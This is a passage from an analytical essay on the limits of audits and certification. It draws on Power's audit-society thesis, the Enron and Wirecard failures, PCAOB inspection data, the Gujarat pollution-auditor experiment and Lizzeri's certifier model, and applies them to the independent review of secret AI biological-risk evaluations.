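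Maltby mocks Power's statement that the definition of audit mattered less than how people used the idea. Her example is a personal trainer who offers to audit his clients' muscles. Her point is that if anything called an audit counts as evidence, it is hard to see what could count against the claim that audits are taking over. She also points out that Power contradicts himself about whether auditors check systems instead of activities. In one passage of his essay, financial auditors promote systems audits, and on the next page they find that checklists stifle their judgment.

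Her history is good evidence against the idea that the demand for audits is a modern anxiety. The English Exchequer already had a powerful audit in the 1170s. In the mid-nineteenth century, cotton mills in Oldham had many small shareholders, who used amateur auditors from their own ranks and relied heavily on audited accounts printed in the local newspapers. These shareholders used audits to find things out. Later in the century, bigger investors bought them out and preferred inside knowledge and financial controls to audits. So auditing can shrink when the people relying on it find something better, although Power called a reduction in it "literally unthinkable".

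The cross-country evidence also fits poorly with Power's argument. Maltby cites a 2004 study of public management in eight countries, in which Christopher Hood and colleagues found that the role of audit had, if anything, declined. They called the thesis of an audit explosion "a textbook case of selection on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases because they show the outcome one wants to explain. For example, someone who studied only marriages that ended in divorce might wrongly conclude that marriage causes divorce. Power had left himself open to this criticism by urging researchers to concentrate on evidence of auditing's bad effects.

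Maltby's most important objection concerns the public. Power's essay describes people as anxious and easily comforted, and regulators as happy with the appearance of control. She points out that it leaves out the investors, employees and creditors who would have liked a warning before a company failed. These people know that audits fall short, and they campaign for better ones. Some audits do produce unwelcome news, even when the audited company pays. In 1997 an Ernst & Young audit revealed lethal dangers to workers at a Vietnamese factory that made shoes for Nike. Failure can also hurt an auditor badly, as when Arthur Andersen collapsed after missing the fraud at Enron. So the quality of an audit can be observed, though with difficulty.

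She ends by suggesting that Power's admirers are professors, doctors and civil servants who resent being accountable to anyone. She may be partly right, but their resentment doesn't affect whether Power's argument is correct, because people can resent an inspection that is also badly done.

Power has accepted much of the criticism. He published his own second thoughts in 2000. In 2003, according to Maltby, he admitted that the evidence of harm was incomplete, but maintained that his hypothesis was "most interesting at precisely the point where systematic evidence may be most limited". In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) named three weaknesses that critics had found: too much attention to Britain, a tendency to select on the dependent variable, and no theory of the mechanism that keeps auditing going.

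In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2021), Power argued that earlier theories explained why organisations adopt dubious practices: the practices make them look legitimate. The theories were worse at explaining why the practices persist and grow when nearly everyone complains about them. His answer is the audit trail, the chain of records that lets someone retrace what was done. Suppose a nurse turns a patient in bed and ticks a box. The ward adds up the boxes, a manager reports the total, and an auditor traces the total back to the boxes. Next time, the nurse thinks about the box while turning the patient, and the hospital treats the total as a fact about care. Nobody has to believe in the system for it to continue, because each round of records prepares for the next. Power also allows that auditing may add value, a milder position than that of the 1994 essay.

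The critics have therefore weakened the claims that auditing is spreading everywhere and that its spread cannot be reversed. But they have barely addressed the central problem, which is that a person who sees only an auditor's signature learns little about the work behind it.

### Why a review that finds little may be working

A review that finds no errors may still have prevented some. Analysts who expect a reviewer to recalculate their scores will probably recalculate them first and correct any mistakes they find. Similarly, a ticket inspector who finds no fare dodgers on a train may be doing an excellent job, because passengers who expect an inspector buy tickets.

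This is a strong objection to judging auditing by its scandals. The frauds at Enron and Wirecard are famous, but a finance director who considered inflating profits and decided against it because of the auditors has left no record. A history of auditing based on known failures therefore leaves out every fraud that auditors deterred.

An example with invented figures shows the difficulty. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 secret assessments would contain a material error if the analysts expected no serious check, and that the threat of a strict review cuts this to 60. The strict reviewer finds and reports 70% of those 60 errors. A weak reviewer deters no errors, so all 200 remain, and it finds and reports 21% of them. Each reviewer certifies 90% of the sound assessments and every flawed one whose error it does not report.

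| | Strict review that analysts expect | Weak review that nobody fears |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed assessments before the review | 60 | 200 |
| Share of errors found and reported | 70% | 21% |
| Errors found and reported | 42 | 42 |
| Errors that remain | 18 | 158 |
| Chance that a certified assessment is flawed | 2.1% | 18.0% |

Both reviewers report 42 errors, but one misses almost nine times as many as the other. An outsider who knows only the number reported has no reason to favour either explanation.

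A fall in the number of errors found can mean either that the analysts are making fewer errors or that the review is missing more of them. Suppose the strict review arrives one year without warning and finds 140 of the 200 errors. If the analysts learn from this and make only 60 errors the following year, a review that still detects 70% of them will find 42. But the count would also fall to 42 if the analysts learned nothing and the reviewer grew bored or friendly, so that the detection rate dropped to 21%. A developer could truthfully announce that its reviewers were finding 70% fewer errors whether the analysts' work had greatly improved or the quality of the review had collapsed.

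The strict reviewer's certificate has a likelihood ratio of 3 whether or not anyone fears the review. Deterrence lowers the starting chance of error from 20% to 6%, which reduces the share of the strict reviewer's certified assessments that are flawed from 7.7% to 2.1%. The likelihood ratio does not capture this benefit, because it measures only how well the reviewer separates good work from bad.

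The objection is strong, but it supports real checks far better than ceremonial ones. A dummy speed camera slows drivers only until they find out that it is a dummy. Analysts quickly find out when a review is ceremonial, because they hand over the files. They also need something to lose if their errors are found. If the reviewer mentions errors privately and the developer quietly fixes them, the analyst responsible may suffer only brief embarrassment.

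Fear of a review also does little to prevent mistakes that people do not know they are making. More care would stop someone from writing 52 for 25, and the prospect of a critical reader might discourage a flattering comparison group. Neither would help analysts who mistakenly believe they have drawn out everything a model can do, or a team that has never thought of the route to harm its evaluation misses. These are among the most worrying errors in a biological evaluation, and a reviewer has to find them by checking the evaluation itself.

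Expecting a review can even make the analysis worse, if analysts put their effort where the reviewer looks. A reviewer who reads only the final report, for example, will encourage analysts to spend time polishing the writing instead of improving the analysis.

In principle, an experiment could measure the deterrent effect by warning half of the teams that a review was coming, saying nothing to the other half, and then reviewing everyone. With the figures above, the 500 warned teams would produce 30 flawed assessments and the 500 others would produce 100. The strict reviewer would find 21 and 70 of these, and the weak reviewer about 6 and 21. Both reviewers would find about 30% as many flawed assessments among the warned teams, because the detection rate cancels out when it is the same for both groups. For the same reason, the experiment would not reveal the detection rate, which needs another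 method, such as inserting known mistakes. There are also far fewer than 1,000 secret biological evaluations to experiment on, and with a handful of developers, chance would obscure the effect.

### From routine audits to a secret evaluation

Power's premise about hidden quality carries over best. Secrecy makes the problem worse, since the public cannot see either the review or the thing under review. Meyer and Rowan noted that customers can inspect a car and prove it defective, while it is much harder to discredit a high school graduate. A secret evaluation falls between the two. The public cannot examine it, but another team with access to the model could rerun the test and discover that the developer's "no" was wrong. The quality of the analysis is hidden because people have decided to hide it, sometimes for good reasons, and they could show it to more reviewers.

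The premise that demand outruns the ability to inspect applies only partly here. No auditor can check every transaction of a multinational company, but a biological evaluation is usually small. Anthropic's crop-disease exercise had five teams, and the 2025 laboratory trial had 153 participants and five tasks. A competent reviewer with a few weeks and the raw data could review much of that. Computers also keep records that auditors in the 1990s did not have, and Power (2022), in *Theorizing the economy of traces*, says that his older account needs changing for a world in which digital systems constantly record what people do. With a language model, the record can include every question and answer. A reviewer who does not read them has usually lacked permission, time or expertise, and the developer controls the permission.

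A reviewer of these evaluations can therefore choose whether to check the developer's procedures or the evaluation itself, whereas a company's auditor has little choice but to check procedures. The reviewer could confirm that the developer followed its own policy, that the right committee approved the result, and that the report covered every item on a checklist. All of this could be true even if the analysis was bad. The STREAM reporting standard has the same limitation. Such a review may be worth having, but its certificate should not imply that anybody checked the numbers.

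The premise that organisations reshape themselves holds only if reviews are routine, because a developer cannot adapt to a review that happens once. It does apply to reviews of regular documents, such as Anthropic's risk reports, because a company that gets the same questions each time will learn to keep the files that answer them. Developers would then probably favour question benchmarks, which give a clean score and a complete record, over the judgment of a red-teamer, which is harder to document. That would be unfortunate, given Ho and Berg's doubts about what a high benchmark score means. However, benchmarks also cost little to run, so their popularity is not evidence that developers choose them to please reviewers. The deterrent effect also depends on reviews being routine, because analysts can prepare only for a review that they expect.

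Power's premise that failures lead to more auditing is the one that applies least well to secret evaluations. It describes an established institution, in which laws require an audit every year and a large profession supplies it. A developer that hires a reviewer for one secret evaluation may not hire one for the next. If a serious mistake came to light and developers commissioned more reviews, this would not prove Power right, because more checking is also the sensible response if checks work. It would support his argument if the new reviewers saw no more of the evidence than the old ones had.

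## Audit failures in finance

When an audited company collapses, investigators can read the auditors' emails and working papers to learn how it received a clean opinion. Biological evaluations have no comparable public record, so finance is the best place to see how a reviewer misses an error, or finds one and signs off anyway. A reviewer has to get the evidence (access), notice the problem (discovery), decide that it matters (judgment) and tell the people who rely on the review (reporting). The audits of Enron and Wirecard, two of the best-known failures, went wrong at different stages.

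### What an audit promises

The auditor of a company's annual accounts promises reasonable assurance, meaning high confidence but not certainty, that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. A misstatement is material if it could reasonably change the decisions of someone who relies on the accounts. Auditors often start with a rough threshold, such as 5% of profit before tax. At a company that earns €100 million before tax, they would worry about a €10 million mistake but usually let a €1 million one go.

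Auditors also work from samples. Suppose a company has 10,000 invoices and the auditor checks 60 at random. If 5% of the invoices are wrong, the chance that all 60 are correct is under 5%. If only 1% are wrong, that chance is about 55%. Because random samples often miss rare mistakes, though they are good at finding common ones, auditors usually examine the largest items one by one.

The audit risk model tells them how hard to look:

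Audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor gives a clean opinion on materially misstated accounts. Inherent risk is the chance that a material misstatement would arise if the company had no internal checks. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to catch it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests then miss it too.

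For example, an auditor might put inherent risk at 80% and control risk at 50%, which leaves a 40% chance that the accounts are materially wrong before testing. To bring audit risk down to 4%, the auditor can accept a detection risk of at most 10%, so the tests have to catch nine misstatements in ten. Among 100 such companies, 40 would have misstated accounts. The tests would catch 36 of them, and the other four would wrongly get a clean opinion.

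The model's weak point is that the auditor has to estimate the first two risks. Suppose the auditor is impressed by the company's controls and puts control risk at 25%. Detection risk can then rise to 20%, which means less testing, and audit risk still seems to be 4%. But if the finance director can override the controls whenever he likes, control risk is really 100% and audit risk is 16%. Senior managers are best placed to override controls. The model also omits the possibility that an auditor finds the misstatement and signs anyway, which the second step of DeAngelo's definition of audit quality covers.

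In 1993, the accounting researcher Brenda Porter split the expectation gap between auditors and the public into parts. Some expectations are unreasonable, such as the belief that a company with a clean audit opinion cannot go bankrupt. Others are reasonable, but auditors fail to meet them, either because auditing standards require too little or because auditors do not follow the standards. After a scandal, it matters which part was to blame, because better public education would fix only the unreasonable expectations.

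### Enron: the auditor knew a good deal

Enron was an energy trader and the seventh largest public company in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. It had sold assets to partnerships whose accounts it kept separate from its own. Its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, managed some of these partnerships, including a pair called LJM. A committee of Enron's board published its findings two months after the bankruptcy in Powers's *Report of the Special Investigation* (2002). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*, the committee found that Enron had bought back the assets in five of seven such sales, sometimes within months. It also found that LJM claimed a profit every time, even when the asset seemed to have lost value. The transactions inflated Enron's reported earnings by almost $1 billion in about a year.

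Accounting rules let Enron keep a partnership off its books if an independent investor had put in at least 3% of the capital and could lose it (Los Angeles Times, 2002). A partnership called Chewco did not meet this test. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, said the company had withheld the information that would have shown this. If so, Andersen missed the problem because it lacked access to that information. But Andersen also misapplied the 3% rule to a subsidiary of LJM, and accepted responsibility for the resulting error of about $100 million.

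Andersen's senior people were uneasy about Enron by early 2001, and in February they met to discuss whether to keep it as a client. CNN Money (2002) described an email about the meeting that mentioned the LJM deals, their size relative to Enron's income, the amounts kept off the books and Fastow's conflict of interest. According to the email, executives had called some of Enron's earnings "intelligent gambling". Joseph Berardino, Andersen's chief executive, later said that the participants "understood the risk and issues and decided we should go forth".

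In August an Enron vice-president, Sherron Watkins, took her worries about the partnerships to an Andersen employee. The employee wrote in a memo that she "appeared to have some good questions" and called an emergency meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Exec Warned Auditors on Practices*. The auditors at the meeting, including the lead partner on the Enron account, agreed to consult the firm's legal adviser.

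Andersen had discovered the risks, but it is less clear what it told Enron's board. The Powers committee concluded that Andersen had failed to bring its concerns about controls over these transactions to the board's attention. Andersen called this "nothing more than a self-review" meant to shift blame, according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). That reply was convenient for Andersen, but it had a point, because one of the committee's three members, Herbert Winokur, had chaired Enron's finance committee.

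The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which had no such conflict, judged the board more harshly. It reviewed over a million pages of subpoenaed documents and interviewed 13 directors. Its report, *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron’s Collapse* (2002), found that the board had knowingly allowed high-risk accounting and ignored signs of trouble for years. The evidence included briefings in which Andersen had discussed the high-risk areas with the directors. The report also criticised the board for letting Andersen do internal audit and consulting work while serving as the outside auditor.

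The directors had therefore heard at least some of Andersen's worries, but the shareholders heard none of them and received a clean opinion each year. Apart from Chewco, Andersen failed mainly in judgment and reporting. It saw aggressive accounting, decided to accept it, and shared its doubts only with people who already knew about it.

A jury convicted Arthur Andersen in 2002 of obstructing an official proceeding, over the destruction of Enron documents, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions. Neither the jury nor the Court ruled on the quality of the audits.

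In a statement of 2 February, Andersen (2002) blamed poor business decisions by Enron's executives and board for the company's collapse. That may well be true, but investors had relied on the accounts to learn about such decisions.

### Wirecard: a bank balance nobody had confirmed

Wirecard was a German payments company that joined the country's leading share index in 2018. It said that partner firms processed card payments for it in places where it had no licence, an arrangement called third-party acquiring. Wirecard's share of the money supposedly went to a trustee, who kept it in bank accounts. By the end of 2019 these accounts were supposed to hold €1.9 billion, about a quarter of Wirecard's total assets.

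A bank balance is relatively easy to audit. The auditor writes to the bank, which replies directly so that the company cannot alter the answer. Wirecard's auditor, EY, did not do this for several years for the trustee accounts, which were then supposedly at a bank in Singapore. It relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard itself, the *Financial Times* reported in June 2020. Wirecard counted the money as cash, and Rödl & Partner's *Addendum II* (2021), written for a German parliamentary inquiry, addressed that treatment in its review of the 2018 audit.

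EY had reasons to be careful. It had run a special inquiry at Wirecard, code-named Project Ring, into allegations of wrongdoing. Slides by KPMG (2019) record a judgment that the allegations were baseless, and a letter of 10 April 2018 in which EY confirmed that it had stopped work. Opposition members of the Bundestag, in a set of questions titled *Konzernabschlüsse der Wirecard AG*, cited a newspaper report that EY had apparently warned Germany's audit regulator in February 2019 about suspected irregularities in the 2018 accounts. EY still gave those accounts a clean opinion that April. If the newspaper was right, the regulator had been told of a suspicion that investors reading the opinion did not know about.

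Reporters at the *Financial Times* had no power to demand a letter from a bank, but they used internal documents from a whistleblower to check whether the business that supposedly produced Wirecard's money existed. They visited the addresses of partner firms in the Philippines and contacted customers named in Wirecard's files, several of whom had never heard of the partner said to process their payments. The German financial regulator responded in 2019 by filing a criminal complaint against two of the journalists.

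In October 2019 Wirecard hired KPMG, another large accounting firm, to investigate the allegations. According to Ravlic, in *KPMG stymied in Wirecard investigation*, KPMG's forensic examination went into more detail than EY's annual audit, and Wirecard's managers tried to delay it. KPMG asked for better evidence of the payments than EY had accepted, but did not receive it. In its *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation*, dated 27 April 2020, KPMG therefore said that it could not confirm whether the revenues from the partner firms in 2016 to 2018 existed.

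KPMG had not found the fraud, but it got further than EY because it reported what it could not verify. Wirecard tried to present the report as clearing the company. The next morning, Wirecard's *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020) announced that KPMG had identified no incriminating evidence of balance sheet forgery. A few days later, Wirecard (2020) claimed that contracts, accounts and confirmations from the partners and trustees had proved the revenues to the standard of an annual audit. But KPMG's report was public, so investors could compare it with the company's version. Wirecard's shares lost about a quarter of their value on the day the report came out.

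EY now wanted proof for the 2019 accounts. The money had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines, but both banks said the documents showing this were false. On 18 June 2020 Wirecard disclosed that EY could not confirm the €1.9 billion. Four days later it said the money probably did not exist, and on 25 June it filed for insolvency. EY said it had been the victim of an elaborate fraud involving people in several countries. In 2023 the audit regulator nevertheless found that EY had breached its professional duties, fined it €500,000 and banned it from taking on new audits of public-interest companies for two years.

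The first failure at Wirecard was a lack of access, since EY, its auditor, went years without an answer from the bank. But EY could have insisted on an answer and refused to sign off on the accounts without it, as it eventually did. Its more serious failure was to judge that a trustee's word was a good enough substitute.

### How often audits fall short

Two scandals say little about the many thousands of audits that cause no trouble. Regular inspections give a better idea. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron, inspects firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Its most serious common finding, a Part I.A deficiency, means that the auditor did not have enough appropriate evidence to support its opinion when it signed. The latest results for the six largest firms came out on 13 August 2026, and Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four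 firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these rates for the audits inspected:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| These "Big Four" combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Smaller firms tend to do worse. PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) estimated a deficiency rate of 39% across all the firms inspected in 2024, and 61% among firms that are outside the global networks and inspected only every three years. The PCAOB inspects audits of brokerage firms under a separate programme, and it found faults in 66% of those it selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

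An audit can be deficient even when the company's accounts are right, so a 33% deficiency rate does not mean that a third of the accounts were wrong. In PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), three of 64 audits were deficient. In one of them, Deloitte had not tested any controls over the prices a company used to record some of its revenue, and it had used too small a sample to check the revenue of one business unit. The revenue might still have been right. Inspectors often cannot tell, because they see the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures but not the company's own books. They did not find that Deloitte's opinion was incorrect in any of the three cases.

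An auditor can also gather plenty of evidence, pass an inspection and still be fooled by a good forgery. A deficiency rate measures how often inspectors thought there was too little evidence in the parts of the audits they looked at, so a rate of 5% does not mean that auditors catch 95% of misstatements.

The PCAOB also picks most audits because they look risky, so the rates probably overstate how common deficiencies are across all of a firm's audits. At Deloitte in 2025, it chose 48 audits for risk and 12 at random, and a special team chose another four. All three deficient audits were in the group chosen for risk. The lack of deficiencies in the random group is mildly encouraging, but even if 10% of all Deloitte's audits were deficient, a random sample of 12 would include no deficient audits about 28% of the time.

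The fall in the Big Four's rate from 20% to 8% is harder to interpret. EY attributes its own improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and people. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a sceptical post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, puts the odds that chance alone produced the fall at 1 in 14,000, a figure its author calculated with an AI model and then checked. It adds that the earlier trend would have brought the rate down only to between 14% and 17%. Over the same period, the PCAOB's parent regulator replaced all but one of the board's members and cut the board's budget. The post suggests that the board or its parent may have removed findings under pressure from the firms, but admits that this is speculation about a confidential process.

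A falling count could again mean better audits or weaker inspections, and the PCAOB warns that its results are not necessarily comparable from year to year. The next results may be even harder to interpret, because the PCAOB's proposed objectives include focusing inspections on firms' systems of quality control, according to the Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents the profession. That may be a sensible use of a smaller staff, but it would move inspectors further from the audits, much as Power described.

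### Who finds the fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Auditors exposed about 10% of them and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, about 7%. Employees exposed about 17%, the media about 13% and industry regulators about 13%. Employees exposed more partly because they often learn of a fraud by doing their jobs.

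*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the latest survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), attributes an even smaller share of detected frauds to auditors. The association's members reported on 2,402 frauds that people had committed against their own employers. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Internal audit found 15% and external auditors found about 2%, although 83% of the victims had an external audit of their accounts.

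But most of these were not the kind of fraud that external auditors look for. About 90% of the cases involved the theft or misuse of a company's assets, with a median loss of $100,000. A large company's auditor could do the job properly and still miss a loss of that size. Only 6% involved false accounts, where the median loss was $1 million. This probably explains much of the difference between 2% and 10%, as Dyck and his colleagues studied large companies and bigger frauds.

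Neither figure measures how often auditors detect fraud, because both studies leave out undiscovered frauds and attribute each discovered one to whoever found it first. A better employee hotline would therefore lower the auditors' share even if audits didn't change, since employees would report some frauds before auditors found them.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales's *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024) estimates that in normal times only about a third of corporate frauds come to light, by any route. When Andersen collapsed, its former clients had to find new auditors and came under closer scrutiny from everyone else. The economists compared the frauds that came to light at these companies with those at other companies. Their estimate assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed nearly all of their frauds. If it missed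 some, the true share is even lower.

### Watchdogs and bloodhounds

Auditors usually respond to figures like these by saying that they were not hired to look for fraud. They cannot search homes or compel people to testify, and a group of managers with forged documents can fool a careful professional. The English Court of Appeal accepted a version of this argument in 1896, in a case about the Kingston Cotton Mill. The mill's manager had exaggerated its stocks for years, and the auditors had taken his word for the figures. One judge called an auditor "a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound", and the court held that the auditors were not liable.

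The reply is fair for small thefts, but it has been a weak defence for large ones since 1938, when McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, turned out to have invented millions of dollars' worth of inventory. The profession responded by requiring auditors to attend inventory counts and to write to the people who supposedly owed a company money. Under modern standards, reasonable assurance also explicitly covers material misstatements caused by fraud, and confirming €1.9 billion of cash did not require detective work.

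For biological evaluations the reply matters less, since the mistakes of most concern are honest ones and do not involve forged documents.

There is also good evidence that ordinary audits improve accounts. *The Effect of Audit Adjustments on Earnings Quality* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2016) compares Chinese companies' figures from before and after their audits, and finds that the changes auditors required improved the quality of reported earnings by standard measures. This evidence is unusually direct, because the public normally sees only the corrected accounts. *The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing* (Minnis, 2011) finds that private American companies with audited accounts paid lower interest, and that their accounts better predicted future cash flows. Companies that choose an audit may be better run in the first place, so some of that difference may not be due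 to the auditors.

ACFE's survey also links external audits, like the other 17 controls it covers, to smaller losses and faster detection. Again, the audits may not be the cause, since a company that pays for one probably takes other precautions too. But external audits were never the main way to catch a dishonest cashier, so the 2% figure doesn't show that they are useless.

### No bank to write to

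Agreed accounting standards helped make it possible to say exactly what went wrong at Enron and Wirecard. The 3% rule was crude and Enron exploited it, but anyone with the documents could work out whether a partnership met it. AI-biosecurity evaluations have no comparable rule for how many elicitation attempts are enough, or for how to weigh five teams' results in a crop-disease exercise against the impressions of a few red-teamers. Two competent reviewers could read the same evidence on Anthropic's CB-2 threshold and disagree, with no standard for showing that either was wrong.

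An outsider could also confirm whether the money was in the bank by asking the bank. Nobody knows whether a model could replace a world-leading specialist in a weapons programme, so a reviewer who consults another expert gets a second opinion rather than confirmation.

A reviewer can check some parts of an evaluation at the source, much as an auditor confirms a bank balance with the bank. The reviewer can get the graders' marks from the graders instead of from the developer's spreadsheet, check the model's answers against the original logs, and recalculate the scores. This would catch a misreported result, which could change the conclusion when a score is as close to a threshold as Claude Opus 4's uplift was.

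The audit risk model does not carry over well either. Auditors estimate inherent risk and control risk from long experience of similar companies, and even then they can be badly wrong. There have been few secret biological evaluations, and nobody has re-examined enough of them to say how often the analysis was flawed before review. A reviewer could fill in the formula and get a precise-looking number, but the values for inherent risk and control risk would be guesses.

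## Who appoints, pays and can silence the reviewer

Enron and Wirecard paid the auditors who approved their accounts, and an AI developer may likewise pay the people who review its evaluations. Critics of such arrangements usually ask whether the reviewer is independent. The word can mean at least four things:

- No financial stake. The reviewer earns the same whatever the verdict, owns no shares in the developer and does not depend on it for future work.
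- Appointment by someone else. The developer cannot pick a reviewer it expects to be gentle, or replace one who was not.
- Freedom over method. The reviewer decides which claims to examine, what data to ask for and how long to spend.
- Freedom to publish. The reviewer can tell the public the verdict and the reasons for it, even if the developer dislikes them. A publication veto removes this freedom. A right to redact particular details does not, as long as readers can still see the verdict and the main reasons.

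A reviewer can be independent in some ways but not others. Wirecard hired and paid KPMG for its special investigation, but the findings still became public and damaged the company. A professor who reviews a secret evaluation for free has no fee to lose. However, the developer could accurately call her an unpaid outside expert even if it had picked her because she was friendly, given her a ten-page summary and kept the right to approve her statement.

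A reviewer's freedom to choose methods mainly affects whether they discover an error, and their freedom to publish affects whether the public hears about it. Who appoints and pays the reviewer can affect both. A reviewer who wants the developer's next contract may soften a finding or avoid looking where one is likely.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on how appointment and pay affect reviewers comes from factories in Gujarat, India. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how environmental auditors got their work, then measured how truthfully the auditors reported.

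Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm, whose team visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air emissions and wastewater, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

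The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Some reports sold for as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. At those prices, many auditors presumably did not take all the measurements. The regulator did not believe the reports, so it gave them only a token review.

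The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, Ahmedabad and Surat, for the audit years 2009 and 2010. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose 233 plants for new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
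3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat measurements are called back-checks. Auditors knew that back-checks happened but not where.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

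Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, and that 73% of the plants had readings between 75% and 100% of the limit. The back-checks found 59% of the plants over the limit and only 19% in that range. Someone inventing a reading has good reason to choose a number slightly under the limit, because it passes without looking suspiciously clean.

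Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied. Changing the incentives therefore made the same firms report more honestly, without any need to find more honest auditors.

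About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also lower at the plants under the new rules, by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

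The reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because of how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant was more than ten times over the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times over. A plant slightly over the limit was therefore unlikely to be punished severely, even if its auditor reported honestly.

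The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it cannot show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution at the treated plants jumped just when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, although the researchers had not randomised its timing. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants can still choose their auditors, auditors can win business by being known for leniency, despite the back-checks. Without back-checks, a well-paid auditor can keep the fee and invent the readings. An AI developer that paid its reviewers through a neutral fund but still picked them would be copying only one part of this reform, and that part might have no effect by itself.

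This lesson applies only partly to AI reviews. Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure pollution, but many either did not measure it or did not report what they found. Incentives can help with both problems, but they cannot give a reviewer the skill to recognise weak elicitation. Nor can anyone confirm a judgment about CB-2 the way a second visit can confirm a pollution reading.

Back-checks could still work for the more factual parts of an evaluation. Suppose a reviewer approves 50 factual claims in a risk report, ten of them wrong, and a second cleared reviewer re-examines ten of the 50 at random. There is about a 92% chance that the sample includes at least one wrong claim. The second reviewer would still have to recognise the mistake, but the public would not need to see any of the claims. Over many years, the second reviewer might become as lenient as the first. The study by Duflo and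 colleagues covered only two years, and they warn that back-checkers could eventually collude with auditors.

### Honest certifiers who reveal almost nothing

Many of Gujarat's auditors filed false reports, but even an honest certifier can tell the public almost nothing, because this may be the most profitable policy. The economist Alessandro Lizzeri showed how this can happen in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999).

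In his model, sellers know the quality of their products and buyers do not. The only certifier can discover any product's quality at no cost. It announces a fee and a rule for what it will disclose, and each seller then decides whether to pay. The fee is the same for every seller and does not depend on the result. Buyers know the rule, and nobody deceives them.

Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 to a buyer. The certifier charges $49 and gives a certificate to anyone who pays. If every seller pays, certified products are worth $50 on average, so buyers offer $50 and each seller keeps $1. A seller who refuses to pay gets nothing if buyers assume that uncertified products are worthless. Every seller therefore pays the $49, and buyers learn nothing from the certificate.

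If the certifier published the exact value of each product it examined, sellers of poor products would rather not pay. Even if buyers still assumed that an uncertified product was worthless, the most profitable single fee would be $50, which only the better half of the sellers would pay. The certifier's income would drop to an average of $25 for each seller in the market. A seller with a $90 product would prefer this arrangement but has no other certifier to go to.

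If some products are so bad that nobody should buy them at any price, Lizzeri's certifier reveals only whether a product meets a minimum standard. He also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

The result depends on a single certifier, buyers who assume the worst of anything uncertified, and quality that sellers cannot change. Real reviewers may also care more about preventing an attack than about their fees. Still, few people have both the expertise and the permission to review a secret biological evaluation, so one organisation could come close to a monopoly. Once every other major developer had its certificate, a developer without one would look suspicious. Lizzeri's certifier also follows the most common rule for auditors, which forbids fees that depend on the verdict. That rule removes one reason to bias a verdict, but certificates can still be uninformative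 when it is followed.

Competition among reviewers does not reliably solve the problem either. Buyers in Lizzeri's model can favour a certifier that reveals more because they know each certifier's disclosure rule. Gujarat's auditors competed hard, but the plants they audited chose them and wanted low prices and favourable results. A developer that could choose among many secret reviewers could also publish only the verdict it liked best.

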